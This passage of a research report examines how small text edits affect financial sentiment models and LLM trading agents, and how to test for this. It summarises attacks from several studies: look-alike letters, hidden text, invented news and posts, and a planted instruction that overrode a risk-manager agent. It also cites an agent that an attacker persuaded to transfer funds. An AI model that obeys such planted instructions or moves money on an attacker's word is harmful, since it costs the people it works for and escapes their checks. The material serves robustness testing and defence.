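Human readers could settle many of these doubts, but they may not always agree with the tester that an edit is neutral. The labels in the Financial PhraseBank record how people judged each sentence, and wording may affect those judgments too. For example, a few annotators might mark a sentence as negative because it says sales should "fall between" two figures. If a fifth of them did, FinBERT's answer would still be wrong by majority vote, but the edit would not be perfectly neutral for human readers either. To measure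 this effect, a researcher could have new annotators label the originals and the paraphrases without knowing which is which, then subtract the human flip rate from the model's.

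## What does a changed prediction cost a trader?

Suppose a company has nine headlines in one day, and an edit to one of them lowers that headline's sentiment score from 0.9 to -0.9. The system described at the start averages scores over the day and then over seven days, which removes most of this change before it can affect the trade. The table compares this case with the same change on a day with only one headline, when sentiment and the price forecast have equal weight.

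| | Nine headlines that day | One headline that day |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the headline's score | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fall in the day's mean | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Fall in the seven-day average | 0.029 | 0.257 |
| Fall in the combined score | 0.014 | 0.129 |

The edit changes the trade only if it lowers the combined score past a threshold. If the system buys above 0.05 and sells below -0.05, the edit in the nine-headline case turns a buy into a hold when the original score was between 0.050 and 0.064. In the one-headline case, it turns a buy into a sell when the original score was between 0.050 and 0.079, and into a hold when it was between 0.079 and 0.179.

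Changing a buy to a hold usually costs less than changing it to a sale. If the shares rise 2% the next day, buying 100,000 dollars' worth earns 2,000 dollars and holding cash earns nothing. Selling the same amount of borrowed shares loses 2,000 dollars, which is 4,000 dollars worse than the original trade. If the shares fall, these costs become gains. Since daily returns are hard to forecast, many changed trades will do better than the originals, so the average cost is much smaller than the cost on a bad day.

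The trades that flip most easily also tend to be worth the least. Someone who tunes the threshold on past data will set it roughly where additional trades stop paying for themselves, so a purchase just above it has an expected profit close to zero. Suppose the combined score is equally likely to be anywhere between -0.2 and 0.2, and that the expected profit on a 100,000-dollar purchase rises by 10 dollars for each 0.01 above the threshold. In the nine-headline case, the edit cancels a purchase 3.6% of the time, and those purchases were worth 7 dollars on average, so the expected cost is about 26 cents. In the one-headline case, the figures are 32% and 64 dollars, for an expected cost of about 21 dollars. The shift in the score is nine times as large, but the cost is 81 times as large, because flips are both more frequent and more expensive. (This counts only lost purchases and treats each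 one as a hold.)

By the same rule, an edit that moves the headline's score from 0.9 to 0 (neutral) costs about a quarter as much as one that moves it from 0.9 to -0.9, because the shift is half as large.

These estimates cover only the changed trade. In a real portfolio, a missed purchase also leaves cash that the system may spend on something else the next day.

### One altered day in a 14-month simulation

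Rizvani and colleagues measured the whole effect, including what happened afterwards. They ran their system from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with a million dollars and charging for each trade. It returned 19.22%, compared with 7.9% for a version that used only prices. In a separate trial for each company and each day it had news, they altered all of that day's headlines about the company, left all other headlines and prices unchanged, and reran the 14 months.

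In one set of trials, the company's name contained the look-alike letters described earlier, and FinBERT failed to match 99.1% of the 6,012 headlines to the right company. Its matching accuracy on unaltered headlines was 90.0%, so the edit lowered it by about 89 percentage points.

The final return fell by 3.67 percentage points on average, or about 36,700 dollars. In the worst trial, which altered Tesla's headlines from 28 February 2024, it fell by 17.7 points. The best trial altered Nvidia's headlines from the next day and raised the return by 4.58 points. The average change, ignoring direction, was 4.46 points. Total losses were therefore about ten times total gains. Since no gain was larger than 4.58 points, at least 8.6% of trials must have raised the return. Even in the worst trial the system made a profit of about 1.5%, so its owner might not have noticed that anything was wrong.

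One day of Tesla news is unlikely to have been worth 17.7 points. The whole news signal added only 11.3 points to the return over 14 months, so that figure implies the system would have done better with no news at all than with all the news except Tesla's on 28 February. The immediate effect of a single missed trade can't explain the loss either. If the system had a tenth of its money in Tesla, the shares would have had to move 177% to cause a loss that large.

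The likely explanation is path dependence, meaning that the result depends on the order of earlier events as well as on current signals. Rizvani and colleagues describe a cascade in which one changed decision moves the portfolio's money and so affects every later decision. For example, a system that misses a Tesla purchase might use the cash to buy Amazon, then have too little left when the next good signal arrives. After a few weeks, it could hold quite different shares from a system that bought Tesla. The most extreme trials altered headlines near the start of the simulation, which left more than a year for such differences to grow.

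The occasional gains fit this explanation, since a different path can also be a luckier one. But luck alone should produce gains about as often as losses if the unaltered run was typical. Losses may be more common because the news was useful and losing it hurt returns. The unaltered run may also have been lucky, so that almost any change would have lowered the return on average. These two explanations are hard to separate because the researchers compared every trial with the same unaltered run. Making small random changes, such as delaying an arbitrary order by one day, would show how much the return varies when no news is misread.

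At least one trading decision reportedly changed in 100% of the FinBERT trials, which is hard to explain. In the earlier example of the Nvidia headlines from 1 August 2024, the edit made the system miss eight headlines with an average score of 0.45. If the system counts a day without news as zero, the seven-day average falls by 0.064 and the combined score by 0.032 with equal weights. A fall of this size would change some trades, but it would change one in every trial only if every company was close to a threshold on the altered day or in the six days after it. Knock-on effects don't explain the result, because some trade has to change first. Perhaps the program handles missing news differently from what the published description suggests, or perhaps the 100% counts something other than buys, holds and sales.

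The results for other models point to the second possibility. The table shows seven of the ten models tested.

| Model | Return on unaltered news | Matching accuracy before the edit | Matching accuracy after the edit | Average size of the change in return (points) | Worst change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 96.7% | 88.4% | 0.5 | -2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 94.5% | 50.0% | 2.0 | -7.0 |
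| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 94.9% | 36.0% | 2.6 | -10.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 91.3% | 12.1% | 3.8 | -15.0 |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 93.2% | 12.8% | 4.0 | -16.0 |
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 90.9% | 11.2% | 3.9 | -16.0 |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 90.0% | 0.9% | 4.5 | -17.7 |

Rizvani and colleagues also report the share of days "impacted" for each model. For every model except FinBERT, this share equals the drop in matching accuracy to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. For example, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 44.5 points, and 44.5% of its days were impacted. A count of changed trades is unlikely to agree this closely with a count of unmatched headlines in nine models, so the impacted share probably does not measure trades independently.

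The models vary widely in how well they recognise the altered names. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, still recognised most of them, and its returns changed the least. The ranking by return on unaltered news is less informative. All ten models' returns are within 4.3 points of each other, and altering one company's headlines for one day moved FinBERT's return by 4.5 points on average, so a gap of that size between two models may be chance.

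The look-alike letters change no fact, and a simple cleaning step can remove them. In separate trials, the researchers added a phrase about losses and layoffs that a program would read but that was invisible to a person viewing the page. The phrase would be bad news if it were true, so this edit is not neutral. It flipped 65.6% of FinBERT's scores between positive and negative. The return fell in 77.3% of trials and by 3.18 points on average. The worst case was again Tesla on 28 February, with the same loss of 17.7 points.

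Across all ten companies, the hidden phrase caused slightly smaller losses than the missing headlines, although its larger effect on the score suggested the opposite. On the Nvidia day, it moved the mean score from 0.50 to -0.89, which lowers the combined score by about 0.10 with equal weights, three times as much as losing the headlines. For Nvidia alone over the whole period, the hidden phrase did cause the larger loss, 3.2 points against 1.7. The ten-company result is another sign that the size of the losses depends more on what happens later in the simulation than on the size of the original misreading.

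### Scoring errors in real markets

In these simulations, the system's trades don't affect share prices. If many funds use the same scores, an error could also move the price. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) studied such errors at RavenPack, a company that sells automated scores for articles on the Dow Jones Newswire. Its program takes about a third of a second to classify an article as good or bad for a company and score its relevance from 0 to 100. RavenPack advised customers to use only articles with a relevance score of at least 90.

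Good news normally raises a share price whether or not anyone scores it, so the effect of a score is hard to isolate. RavenPack improved its program over time and applied each new version to old articles, back to 2004, so the researchers could compare the relevance scores customers saw at the time with those a better program would have assigned. Where the two disagreed, they treated the newer score as correct. An old score could be a false alarm, which marked an article as highly relevant to a company it barely concerned, or a miss, which did the opposite.

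After a false alarm, the price first moved in the direction of the sentiment score about as much as it did after a relevant article. It began to reverse after roughly 30 seconds, about the time a fast human reader needs, and most of the movement was gone after two minutes. To check that the scores caused this, von Beschwitz and colleagues looked at the same kind of article before April 2009, when customers first received the scores fast enough to trade on them. Prices in the first five seconds followed the sentiment score significantly more closely after that date. The evidence for the correction is weaker than the evidence for this overreaction, because the estimated reversal over the rest of the two minutes was about as large as the initial movement but not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the small number of false alarms.

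The market reacted more slowly to relevant articles that RavenPack missed. The share of the two-minute price movement that took place in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage points lower for these articles than for those RavenPack had correctly marked as relevant, a gap of about a tenth of the average share. The comparison covered 321,912 article-company pairs from April 2009 to September 2012. The difference was not significant before the scores went live, so it probably didn't come from the articles themselves.

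The journal version, *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2020), describes the price distortions as small and quickly corrected. According to CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics*, a summary for investment professionals, the researchers concluded in 2018 that the market is "quite resilient against disturbances from inaccurate news analytics".

A mistaken prediction can cost a fund money even if the market corrects itself. A fund that buys within five seconds of a false alarm pays the raised price and trading costs, then sees most of the rise disappear. A slower fund avoids the raised price but may keep the wrong score. Rizvani and colleagues' system would have kept that score in its average for a week after the market had corrected itself.

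Traders also seem to have relied more on RavenPack's sentiment scores when the scores had a better record. The scores' effect on five-second returns almost doubled when their past accuracy for the industry was one standard deviation higher. This adjustment would limit the influence of a scorer whose mistakes show up in its track record, but it may not limit the influence of a brittle one, since accuracy doesn't measure brittleness.

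The study shows what can happen to prices when many customers receive the same wrong score at once. Nobody edited the RavenPack articles to cause these errors, so the study doesn't measure how often a neutral edit would produce one. Its data also end in 2012, before funds could use large language models, whose mistakes may overlap less.

### Do later stages correct an error or spread it?

Some newer trading systems divide the work among several agents. One might read the news and another social media, while a third combines their reports and a fourth checks the risk. If the news agent makes an error, the other agents could outvote it or repeat the error as fact. Most studies of this question inject misleading content, so their rates of changed decisions do not measure how often neutral edits change a decision. They can still show what happens to one agent's wrong answer once it reaches the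 others.

*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated trading in Apple shares during November 2021 with GPT-4o mini. One agent read social media, another read news and a third read company accounts, and a coordinator combined their views. The researchers added invented posts to the social media feed so that they made up 15% to 75% of what the first agent read. The table shows the change in the month's return, in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

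| System and posts | 15% of posts invented | 75% of posts invented |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator, randomly good or bad posts | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| One coordinator, always bad posts | -0.6 | -4.4 |
| Two coordinators, always bad posts | -0.3 | -1.4 |
| A single agent doing everything, always bad posts | -5.2 | -5.4 |

Later stages reduced the error but did not remove it. When 15% of the posts were invented and negative, the coordinator's forecasts fell about half as much as those of the agent that read them. The other two agents read unaltered text, which diluted the error much as averaging one misread headline with eight others does. Combining forecasts would help less if all the agents misread the same reworded article in the same way.

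Posts of random direction did no measurable harm. This is mildly reassuring about neutral edits, which should also push some scores up and others down. But the test covers only one company in one month. Sua and colleagues found that the systems ranked in the same order with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. They also point out that persistent bad news could have a different effect in a falling market, where it would sometimes be right.

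Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, covered more ground, with Bitcoin and four technology-related shares over 61 trading days in early 2026. In one comparison, they replaced a tenth of the news articles with invented ones and recorded how often GPT-4.1 agents switched to the decision that the articles favoured. When the articles favoured selling, a system in which three agents voted switched 0.7% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a system with one central decision-maker. When they favoured buying, voting did worse, with 44.2% against 23.6%. (Repeated runs of the same test differed by about 4 points on average, so only the second gap is clearly larger than the noise.)

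The reason is another threshold, the two votes out of three needed to buy. On 44.6% of the days when the system's original decision was not to buy, at least one of the two unaffected agents had already voted to buy, so the misled agent's vote completed the majority. Voting therefore protects a system well only when the other agents agree with each other.

Agents can also spread an error. With the model Qwen3-235B, invented articles that favoured selling succeeded 16.7% of the time against the central system, but 29.0% when the agents first revised their reports after reading one another's. Errors at the last stage matter most because no later stage can correct them. When the researchers used a planted instruction to override the risk manager, which made the final decision, they got the decision they wanted at least 95% of the time.

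Na and colleagues then measured what the changed decisions cost. They took a $100,000 account that could own shares but not bet against them, replaced one day's decision with the one made under attack, and compared the final balances with and without the change.

| What the attack altered | Share of decisions changed | Average effect per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One side of a debate between two agents | 47.6% | -60 dollars |
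| The risk manager's input | 97.2% | -43 dollars |
| Social media posts | 26.9% | -30 dollars |
| News articles | 20.5% | +4 dollars |
| The trading agent's goal | 15.9% | +40 dollars |

The attack that changed nearly every decision did not cost the trader the most money, and two of the five attacks made the trader a little money on average. In four of the five cases, the typical successful attack had no effect on the balance. An order has no effect if it is to sell when the account owns no shares, or to buy when it has already spent its cash. The percentage of trading decisions that an attack changes is therefore a poor guide to losses unless we also know what the account held.

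These amounts are also much smaller than the average loss from one altered day in the simulation by Rizvani and colleagues, which would be 3,670 dollars on an account of this size. The two studies differ in period, shares and rules, but the main difference is probably that Na and colleagues isolated the effect of a single decision, while Rizvani and colleagues let every later trade change too. The smaller figures are closer to the threshold calculation's estimate for an isolated flip.

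Repeated errors can add up to larger losses. With invented articles in the news feed throughout the three months, the voting system's lead over buying and keeping the shares fell from 12.3 percentage points to 0.3, and the central system's lead fell from 5.4 points to 1.4. The heavy loss that Xie and colleagues simulated with altered tweets also built up over about two years. A neutral edit that a news agency makes to every article, such as a change of house style, could in principle cause a similarly lasting error, but these experiments did not test one.

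### Why false news is a different problem

In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to publish a false report of an explosion at the White House, and share prices briefly plunged. Von Beschwitz and colleagues note that some people blamed trading programs, while others mainly blamed human traders. In either case, a reader who believed the report and sold was responding correctly to a false fact rather than showing brittleness, because a real explosion would have been a good reason to sell. If a trader thinks such a report has a 90% chance of being true, and that the market would fall by 5% if it were, the trader's forecast should fall by 4.5%. A model that ignored the false report would probably also ignore a genuine one.

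Small edits can also create false news. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to alter figures, causes and trend directions in Bitcoin news while keeping the text close to the original. The altered items made up 69% of what the trading agent retrieved, and 26.67% of its decisions changed. The edits were found by search, but they also changed material information, so at least some of the changed decisions were reasonable responses to the news the agent received.

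Trading agents have already lost real money in other ways. Na and colleagues cite one agent that sent away a six-figure sum by mistake and another that an attacker persuaded to transfer funds. Making these agents respond the same way whether a text uses "said" or "stated" would not have prevented either loss. The first agent needed a limit on what it could do without approval, and the second needed a check on who was giving it instructions.

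A trader reviewing a costly decision can usually tell whether the model misread an article or the article was deceptive by giving it to a competent analyst who assumes it is true. If the analyst would have made the same trade, the fault lies with the source or the trader's checks on it. If not, the trader can restore the earlier wording and rerun the model to see whether the edit caused the misreading.

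## How can a trading model be tested for sensitivity to neutral edits?

Testing a model's accuracy requires the right answer for each headline, which someone must write by hand or infer from noisy share returns. Testing for brittleness requires only two versions of a text that should get the same answer. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as a rule of the form

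$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_{\text{out}}(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

A test can specify how a model's outputs must be related when its inputs are related in a certain way. For neutral edits, the rule is that if x₂ is a neutral edit of x₁, the model f must give the same output for both, so f(x₂) = f(x₁).

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research and used 36 of them to test three language models, including GPT-4, in about 560,000 tests. On average, the models violated the relation being tested in 18% of tests, though the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. Comparing answers with correct labels found more faults overall, but testing with relations also found failures that this comparison missed. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes the software, which accepts unlabelled text and has sentiment analysis as one of its built-in tasks.

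*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a related method called CheckList. Its invariance tests make an edit that should not change the prediction, such as neutral edit A ("said" to "stated"). Its directional tests make an edit that should move the prediction in a known direction, such as material edit M ("raises" to "cuts"). A third type, the minimum functionality test, uses simple sentences with obvious answers. Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on three commercial sentiment services, using tweets about airlines. The table gives the share of tests each service failed.

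| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a neutral word with another | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| Swap two adjacent letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Add a random web address or user name | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Add a negative phrase (the score should not rise) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

The first three are invariance tests and the last is a directional test. These results date from 2019, so they are weak evidence of how the services behave now. Some of the replacements were not quite neutral, such as "when" in place of "that" in a question about flying.

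CheckList counts an invariance failure only if the label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. This rule excludes small movements across a cutoff, which is sensible for judging a classifier in general. A trader should count these movements, because even a small one can cancel an order.

### Choosing the headlines and the edits

The headlines should be a random sample of what the system has received, including truncated headlines and stray subscription notices. Standard test sets are a poor substitute, particularly if the model trained on them. The tester should also keep only one version of each story, since near-copies tend to pass or fail together.

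The edits should resemble changes that text undergoes between a newsroom and the model. A reasonable set would include synonyms, deleted photo credits, changed punctuation, single typing errors, reordered clauses and full paraphrases. The tester should report a separate result for each kind of edit, because an overall average depends on how many of each kind the tester wrote.

General-purpose lists of relations need checking before use in finance. One rule in Cho and colleagues' list is that changing the tense should not affect sentiment, but "raised its forecast" and "will raise its forecast" are different news. Another rule requires sentiment to become stronger when nouns and adjectives are in capitals. A trader would want capitals to have no effect, since some news feeds print every headline in them.

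Cho and colleagues examined 937 rule violations by hand and judged only about 60% of them genuine. If that share held for all the violations, the true failure rate would be nearer 11% than 18%. A trader should therefore have people who know the industry check every pair, before the model runs or at least without seeing its output. A checker who knows that the model changed its answer may look harder for a difference in meaning and excuse a real fault. Checking only the pairs where the answer changed also makes the failure rate look too low, because faulty edits that did not change the answer are still counted in the total.

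The tester should settle the edits and the analysis before running the model. If they rewrite an edit after seeing that it had no effect, they are searching for edits that work, and the result no longer describes random edits. In one of their experiments on financial advice in *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) committed their prompts and analysis code before collecting any answers.

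### Controls that should change the answer

A model that calls every headline positive would pass any test made only of neutral edits. The test therefore also needs a material edit of each headline, which should change a good model's prediction.

Yang, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Measuring Consistency in Text-based Financial Forecasting Models*, show why. Their tool, FinTrust, tests models that predict whether a share will rise or fall from the transcript of an earnings call, in which executives discuss results with analysts. It alters the transcripts in four ways:

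- **Symmetric:** it reorders the parts of each sentence, and the prediction should stay the same.
- **Transitive:** it replaces "we" with the name of the most valuable company in the same industry, and the prediction should stay the same.
- **Additive:** it joins two transcripts that have the same label, and the prediction for the pair should match the predictions for each.
- **Negation:** it replaces words with their opposites, and the prediction should reverse.

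The table shows how often four models behaved as required when forecasting 30 days ahead. XGBoost is a conventional machine-learning method and the other three are neural networks.

| Model | Symmetric | Transitive | Additive | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 99.1% | 99.1% | 74.3% | 0.9% |
| Event | 97.3% | 97.3% | 80.5% | 1.8% |
| MRDM | 88.5% | 92.9% | 73.5% | 5.3% |
| XGBoost | 99.1% | 76.1% | 50.4% | 35.4% |

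HTML probably predicts a rise for nearly every company, whatever the transcript contains. It looks almost perfectly stable under reordering, which is the closest of the four edits to a neutral one, but it also kept its prediction in 99.1% of cases when the words were reversed. In a trading simulation without costs, its profit was only 2% higher than that of a strategy that bought every share.

Yang and colleagues average the four results into one consistency score. A model that always predicted a rise would score 100% on three tests and 0% on the fourth, averaging 75%. That is higher than the best score of any model they tested at any forecasting period, which was 73.9%. A trader should therefore report the results for neutral and material edits separately.

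The transitive test is not neutral in this report's sense, because it attributes one company's statements to another. The negation test reverses words by rule, which may make a long transcript confusing instead of turning it into clear bad news. Two of the researchers checked 40 transcripts and their altered versions and found that nearly all had the intended meaning, but both were computer scientists who knew the purpose of the edits.

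*Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested how much language models rely on a single sentence. It used 8,868 analysts' reports that open with a rating of the company's shares (bullish, neutral or bearish). Each model rated the shares after reading the report with the original rating, without it, and with a false rating in its place.

GPT-5.1's rating matched the analyst's in 94.6% of cases when the analyst's rating was present and 87.4% when it was absent. With a false rating, the model's rating matched the false one in 33.5% of cases. Some of those matches could be coincidence, because the model's rating differed from the analyst's in 12.6% of cases without any rating present. The false sentence must therefore account for at least 21 of the 33.5 percentage points. For the small model gemma-7b, the model's rating matched the false one in 11.5% of cases, and coincidence could explain all of them.

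None of these edits is neutral, since investors may act on an analyst's opinion. But there was little reason to follow the analysts' opinions here, because their ratings matched later returns only 33% of the time, about the same as guessing among three categories. A trader can use the same three versions to test how much any suspicious sentence in a news feed affects the model's prediction.

### Measuring run-to-run noise

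To measure run-to-run noise, the tester runs the original text again with the same model version, instructions and settings.

Bakshi and colleagues used this control in a study of how much of their savings people should hold in shares. They gave seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the profiles of 800 real American households. These households had reported in a survey, in 2007 and again in 2009, how much financial risk they would take. The researchers changed only this answer and kept all other facts at their 2007 values.

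Noise cannot explain most of the movement in the models' recommendations. Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended percentage in shares moved by 24 to 35 points on average, depending on the model. When the researchers sent an identical prompt twice, it moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Lowering the models' randomness setting did not detectably change the size of the response.

This edit was relevant, because a person who becomes more cautious should get more cautious advice. The study is useful here for its method and does not show that the models are brittle. (Bakshi and colleagues also argue that the models respond too strongly, given how unreliably people answer the question, but that argument depends on assumptions about how each model turns a client's attitude into advice.)

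The overall average, 10 to 16 points, includes households that gave the same answer both times. Their two prompts were identical, so any movement was noise. Unchanged pairs can also dilute the average in a test of neutral edits, for example if a program swaps "said" for "stated" and some headlines contain neither word. The tester should leave out pairs in which the text didn't change.

A more accurate way to measure an edit's effect is to run each version several times, average the scores, and compare the averages. Subtracting the average noise from the average score change can understate the effect. For example, if an edit always lowers a score by 0.10 and noise alone moves it by 0.04 on average, the measured change will still average about 0.10, because the noise adds to the fall in some runs and reduces it in others. Subtracting 0.04 would wrongly reduce the estimate to 0.06.

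The direction of the changes matters as well as their size. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) randomly added labels such as "I am a man" to ordinary people's requests for advice. GPT-5.2 recommended investing more in diversified share funds when the label was male. Labels stating the person's race left its recommendations essentially unchanged. Since changes in opposite directions can average to zero, a tester should report both the average change and the average size of the changes regardless of direction.

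### Counting flips

Besides the flip rate, the tester should report the mean absolute score change. For n pairs of an original headline $x_i$ and its edited version $x_i'$, it is

$$\text{mean absolute score change} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s(x_i') - s(x_i)|$$

where s is the sentiment score. Suppose a tester runs 400 headlines, runs them again unchanged, and then runs an edited version of each. Compared with the first run, 8 labels differ on the repeat (2%) and 36 differ after the edit (9%). The edit therefore adds 7 percentage points. If the two rates came from separate samples, the standard error of this difference would be

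$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{400} + \frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{400}} \approx 0.016$$

and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 4 to 10 points.

But both rates come from the same headlines, and one that is close to a cutoff may well flip in both comparisons. A paired analysis takes this into account. Suppose 6 headlines flipped both times, so that 30 flipped only after the edit and 2 only on the repeat. The difference is still (30 - 2)/400, or 7 points, but its standard error is now

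$$\frac{\sqrt{30 + 2 - (30-2)^2/400}}{400} \approx 0.014$$

The interval narrows slightly, to between 4.3 and 9.7 points. Pairing helps more with a noisier model. If the two rates were 20% and 27%, and 70 headlines flipped both times, the interval would be about 1 to 13 points without pairing and 4 to 10 with it.

Repeating each headline once is enough to estimate the average noise but gives little information about any particular headline. If a model labels a headline positive in 60% of runs and neutral in the rest, two runs will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Running the original and edited headlines ten times each would show whether the edit changed that 60%. This costs little for short texts. Bakshi and colleagues paid about $98 for the 47,264 requests in their main audit and its checks.

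If no predictions flip in a test of 300 independent headlines, the true flip rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At that rate, a system that reads 500 headlines a day could misread about five of them. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 headlines with no flips.

Results for edits of the same headline are often related, because a borderline headline's prediction may flip under all of them. Suppose a tester makes ten edits to each of 100 headlines and the prediction flips in 5% of the 1,000 pairs. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6% to 6.4%. If results for the same headline have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 pairs carry only as much information as about 182 independent ones (1,000 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5), and the interval widens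 to about 2% to 8%. When the correlation is unknown, the tester can resample whole headlines with replacement many times, keeping each one's edits together, and see how much the flip rate varies.

The share of headlines that flip under at least one of the ten edits is a different measure, and in this example it could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It shows how often someone could flip a prediction by trying all ten edits and keeping one that works, so it belongs with the results for searched-for edits.

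The tester should also break down the results by how far the original score was from the nearest cutoff. The table shows this breakdown for the 400 headlines, with invented figures.

| Distance from cutoff | Headlines | Flips on repeat | Flips after edit | Flip rate after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 40 | 5 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 110 | 3 | 13 | 12% |
| Above 0.20 | 250 | 0 | 3 | 1% |

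The breakdown helps predict how the flip rate will change when the news changes. If a quarter of headlines fell in the first row and another quarter in the second, the overall flip rate would rise from 9% to about 16% with the same model. The three flips in the last row should be examined closely, because the model changed its answer on headlines that had seemed clear. The distances from the cutoff should come from separate runs, since a score that is near the cutoff by chance in one run will tend to move away in the next.

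### From labels to trades

To measure the effect on trades, the tester puts each edited headline back among that day's other news and runs the whole system, including the step that matches headlines to companies. The trade flip rate is the share of decisions that change between buy, hold and sell. The tester needs to decide whether to edit one headline or to imitate a change of house style by editing every headline from one agency. The tester also needs to repeat the runs with unedited headlines here, too.

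A cost-weighted flip rate gives more weight to the trades that matter most:

$$\text{cost-weighted flip rate} = \frac{\text{expected profit on the orders that flipped}}{\text{expected profit on all orders}}$$

The tester can estimate an order's expected profit from past trades with similar scores. Suppose the system places 60 orders with a total expected profit of 6,000 dollars, and an edit flips three of them. The trade flip rate among orders is then 5%. If all three scores are just past the threshold and each order has an expected profit of 20 dollars, the cost-weighted rate is 1%. This formula leaves out new orders that replace a hold, so the tester should list those separately. An order that reverses from buy to sell should count double. Actual profits would be less reliable than expected profits because a few large price movements could decide the result.

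*Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (Deza, Travers and colleagues, 2021) tested a complete trading system by searching for inputs that would mislead it. The system used FinBERT to score tweets about eight American companies and summarised each day's tweets in 13 numbers, such as the average positive score and the number of tweets. A neural network turned these numbers into a forecast of the day's price change, with a range of uncertainty. If the forecast was above a threshold, the system bought shares in the morning and sold them in the afternoon.

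The search computes the gradient of the forecast with respect to the 13 numbers and finds the number with the steepest slope. It shifts that number slightly in the direction that moves the forecast as intended, provided the number stays within its historical range, and then repeats the process. The search uses the gradient of the forecast because the gradient of the trade is zero until the forecast reaches the threshold, which gives no indication of which number to change. For example, a buy stays a buy as the forecast falls from 4% to 2%.

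For the cable company Charter Communications, raising the forecasts in this way increased the share of days with a trade from 40% to 75% and reduced the average return per trade from 0.32% to 0.17%. Multiplying the share of days by the average return suggests that the total return hardly changed, because the extra trades roughly broke even. With a stricter threshold, the share of days with a trade rose from 7% to 26% and the average return fell from 0.73% to 0.27%. The paper reports that the total return fell to a third in this case, but by the same calculation it rose. If the test had only counted changed trades, both attacks would have seemed to reduce returns.

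Deza and colleagues changed the 13 summary numbers directly, without looking for tweets that would produce the new values, so their results do not show that rewording a tweet could have the same effect. A trader with access to the model could test this by searching for tweet edits that move the summary numbers in the harmful direction, then having people check that those edits are neutral.

Even a thorough test covers only the edits and headlines tried. A search may still find harmful edits when the flip rate under random edits is low, and a failed search does not show that none exist. Proving that for a whole set of edits requires the methods in the next section. A stable model can also make wrong forecasts. The results apply only to the model version tested, so a trader who rents a model should repeat the test whenever the provider updates it.

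## What makes a model less sensitive, and what is lost?

The most reliable way to keep a neutral edit from changing a model's prediction is to undo the edit before the model reads the text. If a cleaning program turns both versions of an article into the same text, even a brittle model will score them alike, apart from run-to-run noise. Remedies later in the system usually only make a flipped prediction less likely. Most remedies also discard some information or slow the response to it, which costs the trader money if the information matters to the company's value.

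### Cleaning the text

Deleting every line that begins with "Photo:" makes neutral edit B harmless and loses nothing an investor needs. Converting all text to lower case would remove the differences caused by a news feed that prints headlines in capitals, but it would also make "US" identical to "us" and the retailer Target identical to the word "target".

Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that changes Cyrillic look-alike letters back to Latin ones. It undid their attack on company names every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. But an attacker can use other characters, such as a vertical bar in place of the "l" in "Goog|e". A filter that changed every vertical bar to an "l" would damage headlines that use the bar as a divider.

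Text can also be hidden in several ways, so a program that removes text marked as "not displayed" can miss text in zero-size letters or in almost the same colour as the background. Rizvani and colleagues found that, of four common tools for extracting text from web pages, only newspaper3k removed hidden text, and none converted look-alike letters by default. They recommend that news vendors publish their cleaning rules and store both the raw page and the version a reader would see.

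Watching for low confidence can't reliably replace cleaning the text. Hidden bad news reversed 40% of the sentiment scores from OpenAI's o3, the lowest rate of the ten models, but it also raised o3's average confidence by 0.31.

A trader could instead choose a model that is less sensitive to altered text. In the simulations described earlier, FinLLaMA earned 2.7 points more than o3 on unaltered news, but one day of look-alike letters changed its return by 3.4 points more than o3's on average. If the whole gap in returns is real and every change is a loss, switching to o3 would raise the expected return only if such an attack was at least 79% likely during the 14 months (2.7/3.4). The filter is a much cheaper defence against this particular attack.

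Cleaning could in principle deal with synonyms too, by replacing "said" and "stated" with one standard word. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, considered this for a vocabulary of 50,000 words. They listed up to eight near-synonyms for each word and merged all words connected by a chain of near-synonyms. One group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Most of the remaining words had no synonyms at all. A short list of checked pairs avoids this problem but covers far fewer edits.

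### Masking company names

A model may score the same news differently for two companies because it associates one name with success and the other with trouble. To prevent this, the system can match each headline to a company, then replace the name with a placeholder such as "Company A" before scoring the sentiment. Headlines that differ only in the company name then become identical.

How much masking helps depends on how much the model uses the company's name. When Rizvani and colleagues disguised Nvidia headlines with look-alike letters, FinBERT's scores hardly changed on most of them, so masking would probably have had little effect too. A large general-purpose model knows more about well-known companies than FinBERT does and may rely more on their names.

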